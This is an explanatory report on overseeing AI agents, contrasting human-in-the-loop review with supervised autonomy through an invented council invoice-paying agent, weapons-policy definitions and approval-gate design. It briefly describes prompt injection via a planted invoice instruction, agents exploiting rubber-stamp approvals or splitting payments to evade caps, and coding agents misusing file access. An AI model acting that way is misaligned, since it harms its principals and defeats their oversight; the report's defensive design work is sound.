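# Human review and supervised autonomy for AI agents: what the terms mean, how much oversight tasks need, and what rules require

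## What authority does an AI agent receive, and from whom?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent told to clear a month's invoices can open files, search a database, send messages and make payments until it finishes or gets stuck. Programmers adopted agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of customer traffic by the AI company Anthropic, found that software engineering still made up nearly half of agent actions in early 2026. Office work has followed. The legal, finance and recruiting departments at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the agent Codex their main AI tool around April 2026, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

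The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. It instead identifies common features, namely some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. Anthropic uses a simpler definition, which counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool is a function that software can run at the model's request, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Anthropic's definition is more useful for questions of authority, because a list of an agent's tools is also a list of what it could do on someone else's behalf.

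### A council's invoice agent

Take an invented case. A city council receives several thousand invoices a month, and its finance department sets up an agent to process them. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to the order the council placed, writes to the supplier if the two differ, and pays. Broken into single actions, the job looks like this:

| Action | Access the agent needs | What changes |
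|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Read access to the invoice mailbox | Nothing |
| Look up the matching order | Read access to the purchasing system | Nothing |
| Record a match or a discrepancy | Write access to the accounts | An internal record, which staff can correct |
| Write to a supplier | Use of a council email address | Someone outside holds a message in the council's name |
| Update a supplier's bank details | Write access to the supplier register | The destination of every later payment to that supplier |
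| Send money | Use of the council's bank account | Money leaves, and the council may not get it back |

Most of what agents do today resembles the top of the table. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, counting an email to a customer as irreversible. Its own model, Claude, classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of the council's exposure, because one wrong payment among a thousand file reads could cause the entire loss while making up only 0.1% of the actions.

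### How an agent takes a step

The model at the centre of an agent produces text. It cannot open a file or move money; the program around it does that. One step runs as follows:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, the goal, a record of the work so far and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes.
2. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs: the order lookup, say, with order number 4471.
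3. The program runs the tool, in this case by querying the purchasing system.
4. The program adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which proposes another call or writes a closing answer.

Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, calls this the agentic loop and finds it in most agents, from coding tools to personal assistants. The model may be working for only a small share of the time an agent runs. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes a night in which one agent managed a series of worker agents as they worked on 11 new features for a phone app. Blahunka timed each tool call from request to result and found that the model was working for 26% of the 14.6 hours, while running tools and idle waits took up the rest.

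Between the second stage and the third, the action is still only a proposal. Software can allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review, and people exercise much of their control over agents at this point. Once the tool has run, the supplier has the email and these checks can no longer stop it.

The fourth stage is vulnerable to manipulation because tool results join the same record as the instructions. An invoice that contains the sentence "send payment to the new account below" reaches the model in the same stream of text as the council's orders. The supplier has no right to direct the council's money, but the text alone does not show which sentences come from someone with that right. IMDA lists this kind of manipulation, called prompt injection, among the risks of agents.

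### Principals and delegated authority

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and gets its authority from. The agent's delegated authority is the set of actions the principal permits, with any limits and conditions. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu trace all such authority back to people and institutions, with automated systems contributing none of their own. A person may hold authority through a role, a contract or a legal instrument, and an organisation may hold it through statute or agreement.

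Statute allows the council to spend public money, and the council's rules allow the finance director to approve payments. The director passes part of that power to an accounts officer, who passes part of it to the agent. Bucci and Lu want organisations to be able to reconstruct this chain afterwards. Otherwise, an auditor may be able to tell that a payment went out, and even that the amount was right, but not whether anyone had authorised it.

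Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* takes the idea of delegation from the study of organisations, where principals delegate because they lack the time or expertise to handle everything themselves, and give up some direct control in return. Mateescu's first condition for legitimate delegation is that the principal has actually authorised it. Passive use of a system, or acceptance of a platform's general terms, does not count as authorisation. If a software update arrives with a payment feature already switched on, the council has not authorised its agent to make payments.

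Bucci and Lu point to a limit in the comparison with a human delegate. An accounts officer who receives an ambiguous instruction can interpret it, ask about it or decline to act, whereas automated systems, they say, act as far as their rules permit. That is too strong for current agents. Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex work, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic cautioned that the agent may not stop at the right moments, so a council would be unwise to leave a limit unstated in the hope that the agent will ask.

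### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything it is technically able to do, as determined by its tools and its permissions on them. Suppose the council tells its agent to pay invoices of up to €5,000 but gives it a bank login that accepts any amount. The agent's action space then includes payments above €5,000, which exceed its delegated authority. IMDA uses "authority" as another name for action space, but Bucci and Lu distinguish the two. The distinction is useful because, where no control enforces the limits of its authority, a system can do anything in its action space, whatever its principal intended. The gap is widest for agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser, because they can do almost anything there that a person could.

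Autonomy is how far an agent may decide and act without asking a person. The people who set up the agent choose how much autonomy it has. Their instructions may prescribe every stage of the work or leave the plan to the agent, and they decide how often it must stop for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a choice made by the people who set up the agent, and defines five levels by the role of the user.

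Action space and autonomy vary separately, as IMDA illustrates with four versions of a programming agent. One can list file names but needs approval to open a file. Another can read any file without approval to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. A third can browse the web and modify files, but either a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. The last writes, tests and releases code independently. Similarly, the council could give its agent full use of the bank account but have an officer approve every payment, which is wide access with little autonomy. Or it could give the agent read access only and let it compare invoices with orders overnight, unsupervised. That agent would have a great deal of autonomy, but its mistakes would only produce an incorrect list until somebody acted on them.

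Greater capability does not by itself bring greater autonomy. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas capability alone would have produced a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company sells agents and acknowledges that the length of a stretch is an imperfect measure of autonomy, but the smooth growth suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models.

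### Limits on authority that passes on

A principal usually delegates only part of its own authority. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing attenuation. The council might first limit the agent's scope, so that it may only pay invoices that match an order and come from suppliers already in the register. It might then set a spending cap, which has to cover the running total as well as each payment. Otherwise the agent could get around the cap by settling a €12,000 invoice in three instalments of €4,000. The permission can also expire on a set date or when a task ends, and the council can revoke it sooner.

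These limits are harder to enforce when a task takes a long time. Prakash describes an agent that orders stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. In that time the manager may leave or the budget may run out. Bucci and Lu therefore want software to check authority when the action runs, because a check at the start of a session can be out of date by then. If the software cannot complete the check, they want it to refuse the action. Even then, a revocation can arrive just as a payment goes out, so the organisation needs a rule for whether that payment completes.

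IMDA also advises organisations to prefer limits built into the systems an agent uses over limits written in the agent's instructions. For example, a payment system that rejects sums above €5,000 will block a larger payment even if the model ignores an instruction not to make it.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person cannot give an agent permissions beyond their own, so a clerk who may approve up to €1,000 cannot set up an agent that approves €5,000. The rule is harder to apply when one agent serves both the clerk and the finance director. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this case poorly and recommends that organisations record the capacity in which the agent acts.

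The same reasoning holds one level down. Agents can call other agents as tools, and the council's agent might start one sub-agent to read invoices and another to draft letters. A sub-agent should never hold more authority than the agent that called it. The excess would have no source, because the calling agent cannot pass on a right that it never received. It would also defeat the limits on the calling agent, which could get a forbidden payment made by asking the sub-agent to make it. In the notation of sets, each grant must sit inside the one above it:

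sub-agent ⊆ agent ⊆ officer ⊆ council

Capping each sub-agent's spending at what the agent has left is necessary but not sufficient. If an agent with €5,000 left starts three sub-agents with a cap of €5,000 each, together they can spend €15,000. The caps together have to total no more than the agent has left.

Existing systems do not reliably enforce any of this. IMDA recommends that authority be non-transferable by default, and says current identity systems do not handle agents that start sub-agents well. Bucci and Lu describe a related problem in which systems often pass on only some of the conditions attached to a grant of authority. For example, a digital credential may record that its holder can pay invoices but omit the requirement for a matching order.

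### Unattended work in late 2026

These details matter more as people watch less of the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. The agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a whole workday checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

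Product defaults have moved the same way. In February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode, which is meant for longer autonomous work, as the default for three subscription plans.

An agent that can run for longer may still have weak judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Similarly, in the council's work, software can check whether an invoice matches an order, but it takes judgment to tell whether a supplier's request to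 change its bank details is genuine. A mistake there sends every later payment to the wrong account.

Before it switches the agent on, the council has three questions to answer. Does overseeing the agent mean that staff approve each action beforehand, or that they watch it and can stop it? How much oversight does each action in the table need? What do laws, government buying rules and contracts require of the council, and whom do they hold responsible for the harm if a supervised agent pays the wrong account?

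## What is the difference between human-in-the-loop review and supervised autonomy?

Suppose the council's agent has matched an invoice to its order and is ready to send the money, but the accounts officer who oversees it is in a meeting. Under human-in-the-loop review, the payment waits until the officer returns and approves it. Under supervised autonomy, the agent pays, and the officer misses the chance to stop it. Under after-the-fact review, the agent also pays, but the officer isn't expected to be watching and checks the payment later, perhaps as part of a sample.

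One question tells these forms apart: what happens if the person does nothing?

| Form of oversight | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop review | Approves or rejects an action before it runs | The action does not happen |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches the agent at work and can stop it | The action happens |
| After-the-fact review | Checks actions, all or a sample, once the agent has taken them | The action has already happened, and any mistake stays in place |

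The council can find out which arrangement it has by leaving a request unanswered in a trial run, whatever the vendor calls the product. The same test applies when requests have a time limit. If the software cancels the payment after an hour without an answer, the officer is in the loop. If it makes the payment after that hour, the arrangement is supervised autonomy with an hour's notice, even if the button on the screen is labelled "approve".

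Each form of oversight applies to an action rather than to an agent as a whole. The council could check the agent's invoice matches afterwards, let it write to suppliers while an officer watches, and hold every change of bank details for approval. If a vendor says its agent has a human in the loop, the council still needs to know which actions wait for approval.

Supervised autonomy also requires that the agent work within set limits, and that somebody monitor it during the work and be able to stop it soon enough to matter. An agent that pays suppliers while nobody watches, and whose payments nobody checks, falls under none of the three forms.

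The "loop" is the cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. In human-in-the-loop review, a person is a necessary part of that cycle. In supervised autonomy, also called human-on-the-loop, a person watches the cycle run and can interrupt it.

### Undersea robots and a ten-level scale

Engineers faced this choice long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. No available robot could do such work alone, and steering every movement from a distance was slow. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine its goals and monitors progress while a computer handles the detailed movements. Supervised autonomy applies the same idea to software agents.

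Sheridan and Verplank also devised a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
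6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only when asked.
9. The computer acts and reports only if it judges a report necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Human-in-the-loop review ends at level 5, and supervised autonomy begins at level 6. The two might look almost identical on a screen, with a proposed action and a button beside it, but if the operator is absent, a level 5 system does not act and a level 6 system does. From level 7, the person learns of an action only after it is over and can only review it then, and at level 9 even that review depends on the computer.

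The scale suits single decisions better than continuous work. It has no level for an officer who watches a stream of payments and can halt the agent between any two of them, which is a common way to supervise agents. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed another weakness by letting each function of a system have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The council's agent might read invoices at level 10 and pay them at level 5.

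### The Pentagon's three categories

The loop phrases spread through the debate about autonomous weapons, where the main US text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The department first issued this directive in 2012. It excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not govern office software, but its definitions are unusually exact:

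- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

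The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "human in the loop", operator-supervised weapons to "human on the loop" and fully autonomous weapons to "human out of the loop". It notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. They fit office agents well but not perfectly. A semi-autonomous missile may decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as a person chose the target. In this sense, a person is in the loop if they make the most important decision, even if the machine makes several others.

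Supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Giving an operator a stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because the weapon will still attack if the operator does nothing. A weapon counts as supervised only if the operator can stop it before the damage is done.

A separate passage of the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that this does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people have read it that way. Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for the policy before its 2023 update. The Congressional Research Service likewise explains that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon before anyone switches it on. According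 to a 2018 US government paper that it quotes, the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

An organisation that promises "appropriate human judgment" over its agent sets an aim for the whole arrangement, including testing and training, but leaves the form of oversight open. People cannot tell from the phrase, for example, whether a person must approve a payment before the agent makes it.

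The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised ones, such as systems that defend a crewed ship by intercepting incoming missiles. These supervised systems may attack only materiel (equipment, not people), and the exemption covers defense against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. If such a system had to wait for an operator to approve each interception, the missile would arrive first.

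A machine can move from one category to another without any change to its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts a person in the loop.

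### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 definitions may soon be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) set no new definitions, but it gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December there was no clear public sign of a new text.

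Congress has been adding duties related to the directive. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a proposal for the following year's act that would specify more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Under the Senate committee's draft, systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to provide enough data for monitoring and keep records of how they selected targets. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the proposal.

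Some lawmakers and analysts also want the definitions to cover more. The House committee's draft would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Such software is more like an office agent than a missile is. If it produces the target list and an officer approves it in seconds, the missile is formally semi-autonomous even though the software did most of the selecting.

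Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version dropped "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person, but writers on AI agents are less strict about who may be an operator.

### Five roles for an agent's user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is whoever asks the agent to do the work, and that may be another AI agent. The five levels, from least to most autonomy, give the user these roles:

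| Role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Direct everything, call on the agent for help and approve any action it suggests |
| Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent | Give advice and preferences, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, help when the agent is stuck and sign off on consequential actions |
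| Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates all five user roles with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As a collaborator, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. As a consultant, the user could tell the agent to postpone the analysis but could not edit its work directly. The approver role differs less from the consultant role. The agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, whereas with an approver it picks a format and asks only for a yes or no.

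Human-in-the-loop review occurs near both ends of this scale. An operator's agent waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions. An approver, at the second-highest level of autonomy, reviews only the actions selected for approval, and the agent takes all other steps without asking. An approver might therefore sign off on three payments without having approved any of the 200 searches and comparisons that led to them.

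Supervised autonomy is weakest when the observer can only switch the agent off. The off-switch stops everything the agent is doing, so an officer who spots one bad payment can prevent it only by stopping the good ones too. An observer who reads the log the next morning is doing after-the-fact review.

The paper's broad definition of a user creates a difficulty when one agent approves another's actions. The second agent cannot act without approval, but no person gives it. This is automated review and does not count as human-in-the-loop review.

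### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the five user roles come with no method for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of its actions. Their own proposal, written at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses two scales. Autonomous Capability Levels run from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, an agent that could run an entire operation. Allowed Autonomy Levels describe what the organisation permits:

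- At A1, "hands on", people do the work and call the agent for single tasks.
- At A2, "instructions on", the agent advises and people act.
- At A3, "eyes on", the agent carries out a workflow under supervision.
- At A4, "mind on", people set goals and constraints but do not supervise individual steps.
- At A5, "mind off", people set policies and the agent makes decisions within them.

An organisation first assesses the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. An agent at C3, for instance, can go no higher than A3. The organisation then considers what could go wrong, whether it could undo the damage and who would be accountable. If the risk is too great, it allows less autonomy. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, it redesigns the application or does not deploy it.

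The ceiling makes sense for complex work but suits simple work poorly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for a less capable agent that acts alone on a simple, well-defined task. A basic program for the council's overnight, read-only comparison of invoices might rate only C1, so the ExxonMobil table would limit it to A1 even though the risk is low.

The A3 level also combines two forms of oversight. An agent may act at A3 if a person approves the action, or without approval if the organisation can reverse the action or otherwise limit the harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent whose changes to stored code can be undone with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. Grouping the two conditions makes sense for managing risk because both limit harm. But a council that knows only that its agent is at A3 cannot tell whether an invoice must wait for the officer's approval.

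### Conflicting uses of the terms

Some writers use "supervised autonomy" to mean almost the opposite of what it means in weapons policy. NHIMG's *Supervised autonomy*, a glossary entry from a publisher on machine identity security, applies the term to an agent that prepares actions but cannot complete high-risk ones until a person approves them. In one example, an agent assembles a purchase request, and the finance department must authorise it if the amount exceeds a threshold. This is human-in-the-loop review for large purchases by the do-nothing test.

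By requiring approval, NHIMG's definition would prevent people from treating a notification or a log as supervision when the agent can still complete an irreversible action. NHIMG is right to warn against that mistake, but its definition leaves no separate name for an agent that acts while someone watches. It could also lead a buyer and a seller to misunderstand each other. If a contract promises supervised autonomy for payments, the council may expect each large payment to wait for approval, while the vendor plans to send it and display an alert.

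In machine learning, "human in the loop" also often refers to people who help train a model by labelling examples, comparing its answers or correcting its mistakes. A clerk might mark 2,000 old invoices as matching or not matching their orders so that a model can learn the difference. If the clerk does nothing, the model has less to learn from, but no payment is delayed. The two meanings can overlap. When an officer rejects a payment, the software may block it and also save the rejection as training data, but only the blocking is oversight of the agent's action.

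The rest of this report uses the do-nothing test to define both terms. An agent that prepares payments for an officer to release is therefore under human-in-the-loop review, even if its vendor uses another term.

### Approving a plan but not its steps

On Monday the officer approves the agent's plan for the week, and the agent makes 60 payments without asking again. Whether the officer approved those payments depends on what the plan contained. If it listed each invoice with its amount and destination account, the officer approved each payment before it went out. If it read "pay all matched invoices", the officer approved a policy, and the agent chose the payments.

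The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects the specific group it attacks, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the operator selects only a type of tank.

Even a specific approval can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which drones are sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The council would face the same problem if a supplier's bank details changed on Wednesday, after the officer had approved a payment to the old account. A payment to the new account would need a fresh decision.

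### Ten seconds to veto

Suppose a defence system detects an incoming missile and gives its operator ten seconds to cancel the intercept. This is supervised autonomy, at level 6 of the ten-level scale, because the system fires if the operator does nothing. The operator may well still feel in the loop, since they have a real decision to make.

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that neither form of oversight guarantees safety when time is short. Both involved the Patriot, a US air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew, with about a minute to decide, launched. A person was in the loop, since the system would not have fired if the crew had done nothing. The British military's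 inquiry found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the computer reported a ballistic missile, and commanders told the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In the other mode, it would not have fired without an order. An operator therefore has to know which mode is active as well as what is on the radar.

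For supervised autonomy to offer any protection, the person must be able to finish intervening before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the harm

If an operator has ten seconds to stop the launch, needs three to notice the alert, and the system takes two to cancel, the operator has five seconds to judge whether the computer is right. That may be enough time to cancel because of a doubt the operator already had, but it is hardly enough to check whether the doubt is justified.

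### Approving everything unread

An officer who clicks "approve" on every payment without reading it is still in the loop by the do-nothing test, because the payments stop if the officer stops clicking. The test classifies the arrangement without measuring how carefully anyone reviews the payments, so experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers miss bad actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents with approvers, and warns that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit it to get risky actions approved.

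The classification does change if the officer selects "always allow". Later payments then go out without the officer approving each one. This is supervised autonomy if the officer keeps watching the payments, but there is no oversight if the officer neither watches them nor checks them afterwards.

### Watching fifty agents

Supervisory control has always raised the possibility of one person overseeing many machines. Suppose an officer watches live screens for fifty agents, checking each for ten seconds in turn. A full round takes just over eight minutes. If a payment becomes final in one minute, the officer will usually see it too late to stop it and, despite the live screen, can only review it after the fact.

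Alerts would help by directing the officer to the agent most likely to need attention, but a payment that raised no alert would probably go unseen. Holding each payment for an hour would also help, because the officer could check on every agent seven times while the payment could still be recalled.

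## How is human review built into an agent's work?

An approval gate is the point in an agent's work where the program holds a proposed action until a person decides on it. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) shows that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents needs only one line of code to mark a tool as requiring approval. Holloran, a software developer, considers adding the pause the easy part. Whether the gate protects anyone depends more on what the reviewer sees and what the software does after the reviewer decides.

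### One payment, from proposal to log

Suppose a heating contractor has billed the council €4,800 for order 4471. The agent has matched the invoice to the order, and its model has returned a call to the payment tool with the supplier, amount, bank account and invoice number filled in. No money has moved yet. An incorrect call would look just as orderly, whether the model had misplaced a decimal point or followed an instruction that someone planted in the invoice.

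The program then checks the call against the council's rules, which can allow it, deny it or require a person's approval. An order lookup runs at once, and a payment above €5,000 is always denied. This payment is below the limit, so it needs approval. Such rules fail when they are based on a tool's name rather than its effects. If payments need approval but changes to the supplier register do not, the agent can replace the contractor's bank details without approval, and an officer will later approve an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong account.

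Next, the agent pauses. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run stops and returns the pending call along with its current state, from which it can resume later. An officer may take hours to answer, so the program should write that state to permanent storage, or an overnight restart could erase the request. While the agent waits, a clerk may pay the contractor by hand, or the contractor may withdraw the invoice.

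The approval request should show the officer the actual inputs to the tool, next to a comparison computed by ordinary code. Holloran advises against relying on the agent's own summary, such as "Paying the contractor for the completed boiler repair". The same model wrote the summary and proposed the action, so a planted instruction that corrupted one may have corrupted the other. Holloran gives the example "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", a mismatch that a reviewer can spot quickly and that a reassuring summary would hide. The council's officer would want to see the amount beside the order total, and the date when the supplier's bank details last changed.

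Even the real inputs may not show a reviewer what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval request was among the causes. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A payment is easier to present for approval because its inputs describe nearly everything it will do.

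The clerk's €1,000 limit must also apply to approvals, or the clerk could bypass it by approving the agent's €4,800 payment. If the officer rejects the payment, Holloran recommends giving the model a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it can correct the call instead of repeating it.

After an approval, the program should run the stored call exactly as the officer saw it. If the model rewrote the call, the new version might name a different account. Like Bucci and Lu, Holloran wants the software to check permissions again at this point.

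One approval must also produce only one payment. A double click, or a server that crashes after paying but before saving, could otherwise pay the invoice twice, for a total of €9,600. Holloran's remedy is to attach each action to the identifier of its tool call and refuse to run an action with the same identifier twice. The model could still propose the same payment under a new identifier, so the council should also refuse a second payment for the same invoice.

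Finally, the software writes a log entry. OpenAI's toolkit records the decision, but the council has to store who approved what, and when. It should also store what the screen showed, because an auditor cannot tell from "approved, 14:05" alone whether the officer overlooked a wrong account number or was never shown it.

### Singapore's checkpoints and Tencent's permissions

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which is voluntary, advises organisations on where to put such gates. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies on the original. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

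- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The second of these would hold the contractor's payment whatever its size. A gate for unusual behaviour is harder to build, because the software needs a record of usual behaviour for comparison. A rule can specify the payment tool in advance, but the software would need past invoices to detect that this contractor has never before billed the council twice in a week.

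IMDA also advises that requests for review be short and make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score, without overwhelming the reviewer with logs or raw data. A yes or no is enough for simple actions such as opening a database, but it may be better to let the reviewer edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects them.

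The framework's example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and that its engineers use. By default, it has these permissions:

| What the agent wants to do | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval needed |
| Edit a file | Approval needed, valid for that session only |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) | Approval needed, then permanent for that project or command |
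| Fetch something from the web | Approval needed |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new tool server first connects |

Approvals for shell commands last longer than those for file edits, even though shell commands can do far more damage than most file edits. A permanent approval lets later commands that it covers run without the engineer's review. Tencent compensates by monitoring for suspicious variations. For example, if an engineer has allowed a command that fetches a page of documentation, CodeBuddy can ask again when a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. Users and organisations can also loosen the defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to passwords or live systems.

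CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps engineers who cannot easily read them. For a database backup, it explains where the copy will go and that the original will not change. But the explanation begins "I'm going to create a full backup", which reads like the agent's own account of what it is doing. Such an account has the weakness that Holloran describes, so the engineer should also see the command.

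### Plans, edits and batches

Experts from AI companies, universities and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 listed four forms of human oversight: approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They would loosen the approval rules for an agent once it had proved reliable.

A person can also approve the agent's plan before work begins. People seem to engage with plans more than with single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because users can reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach, while most single requests probably concern routine commands.

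Letting the reviewer edit a proposed action avoids a round of rejection and retry. Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, offers two tiers of human validation. With user confirmation, the person accepts or refuses the proposed action. With return of control, the person can also change its inputs or add information before it runs. If the contractor had agreed a 5% discount by telephone, an officer could correct the payment from €4,800 to €4,560. The edited call should then go through the rule check again, in case the officer made a typing error.

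In batch review, the agent's work accumulates and a person reviews it all at once. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this for coding agents. The agent works on what appear to be the real files, but the system stores every change separately. At the end, the user sees one list of files added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can commit the changes or discard them. The agent cannot commit its own work. In the researchers' tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

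This is still human-in-the-loop review, because the original files don't change until the user commits. The council could do the same by having its agent prepare a week's payments for an officer to release on Friday. Three instalments of €4,000 on one invoice would be easier to notice in a single list than on three separate screens. But one careless click would release the whole week's payments.

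### Alerts, stopping and undoing

When an agent works without prior approval, someone has to notice if something goes wrong. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to call a tool. Organisations can also use statistical methods to find unusual sequences of actions, or assign other agents to monitor. The council might set an alert for any payment more than three times a supplier's usual amount. An alert alone only prompts an officer to look, and the payment may go through before they do. If the system also holds the payment, the alert becomes an approval gate for unusual cases.

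A stop control has to work whatever the model does next. A typed request to stop depends on how the model interprets it, and it may arrive while a tool is already running. Cancelling the agent's bank login takes effect however the model responds. AGENTSAFE, a framework from IBM, includes steps short of a full shutdown. Operators can first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut off its access to sensitive systems, and use a kill switch only in critical cases. An officer could suspend payments, for example, while the agent continues to match invoices.

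Stopping the agent can leave work half done. If it has paid the contractor but not yet marked the invoice as paid, restarting it could cause a second payment. The council therefore needs a record of the last completed action that does not depend on the agent's memory.

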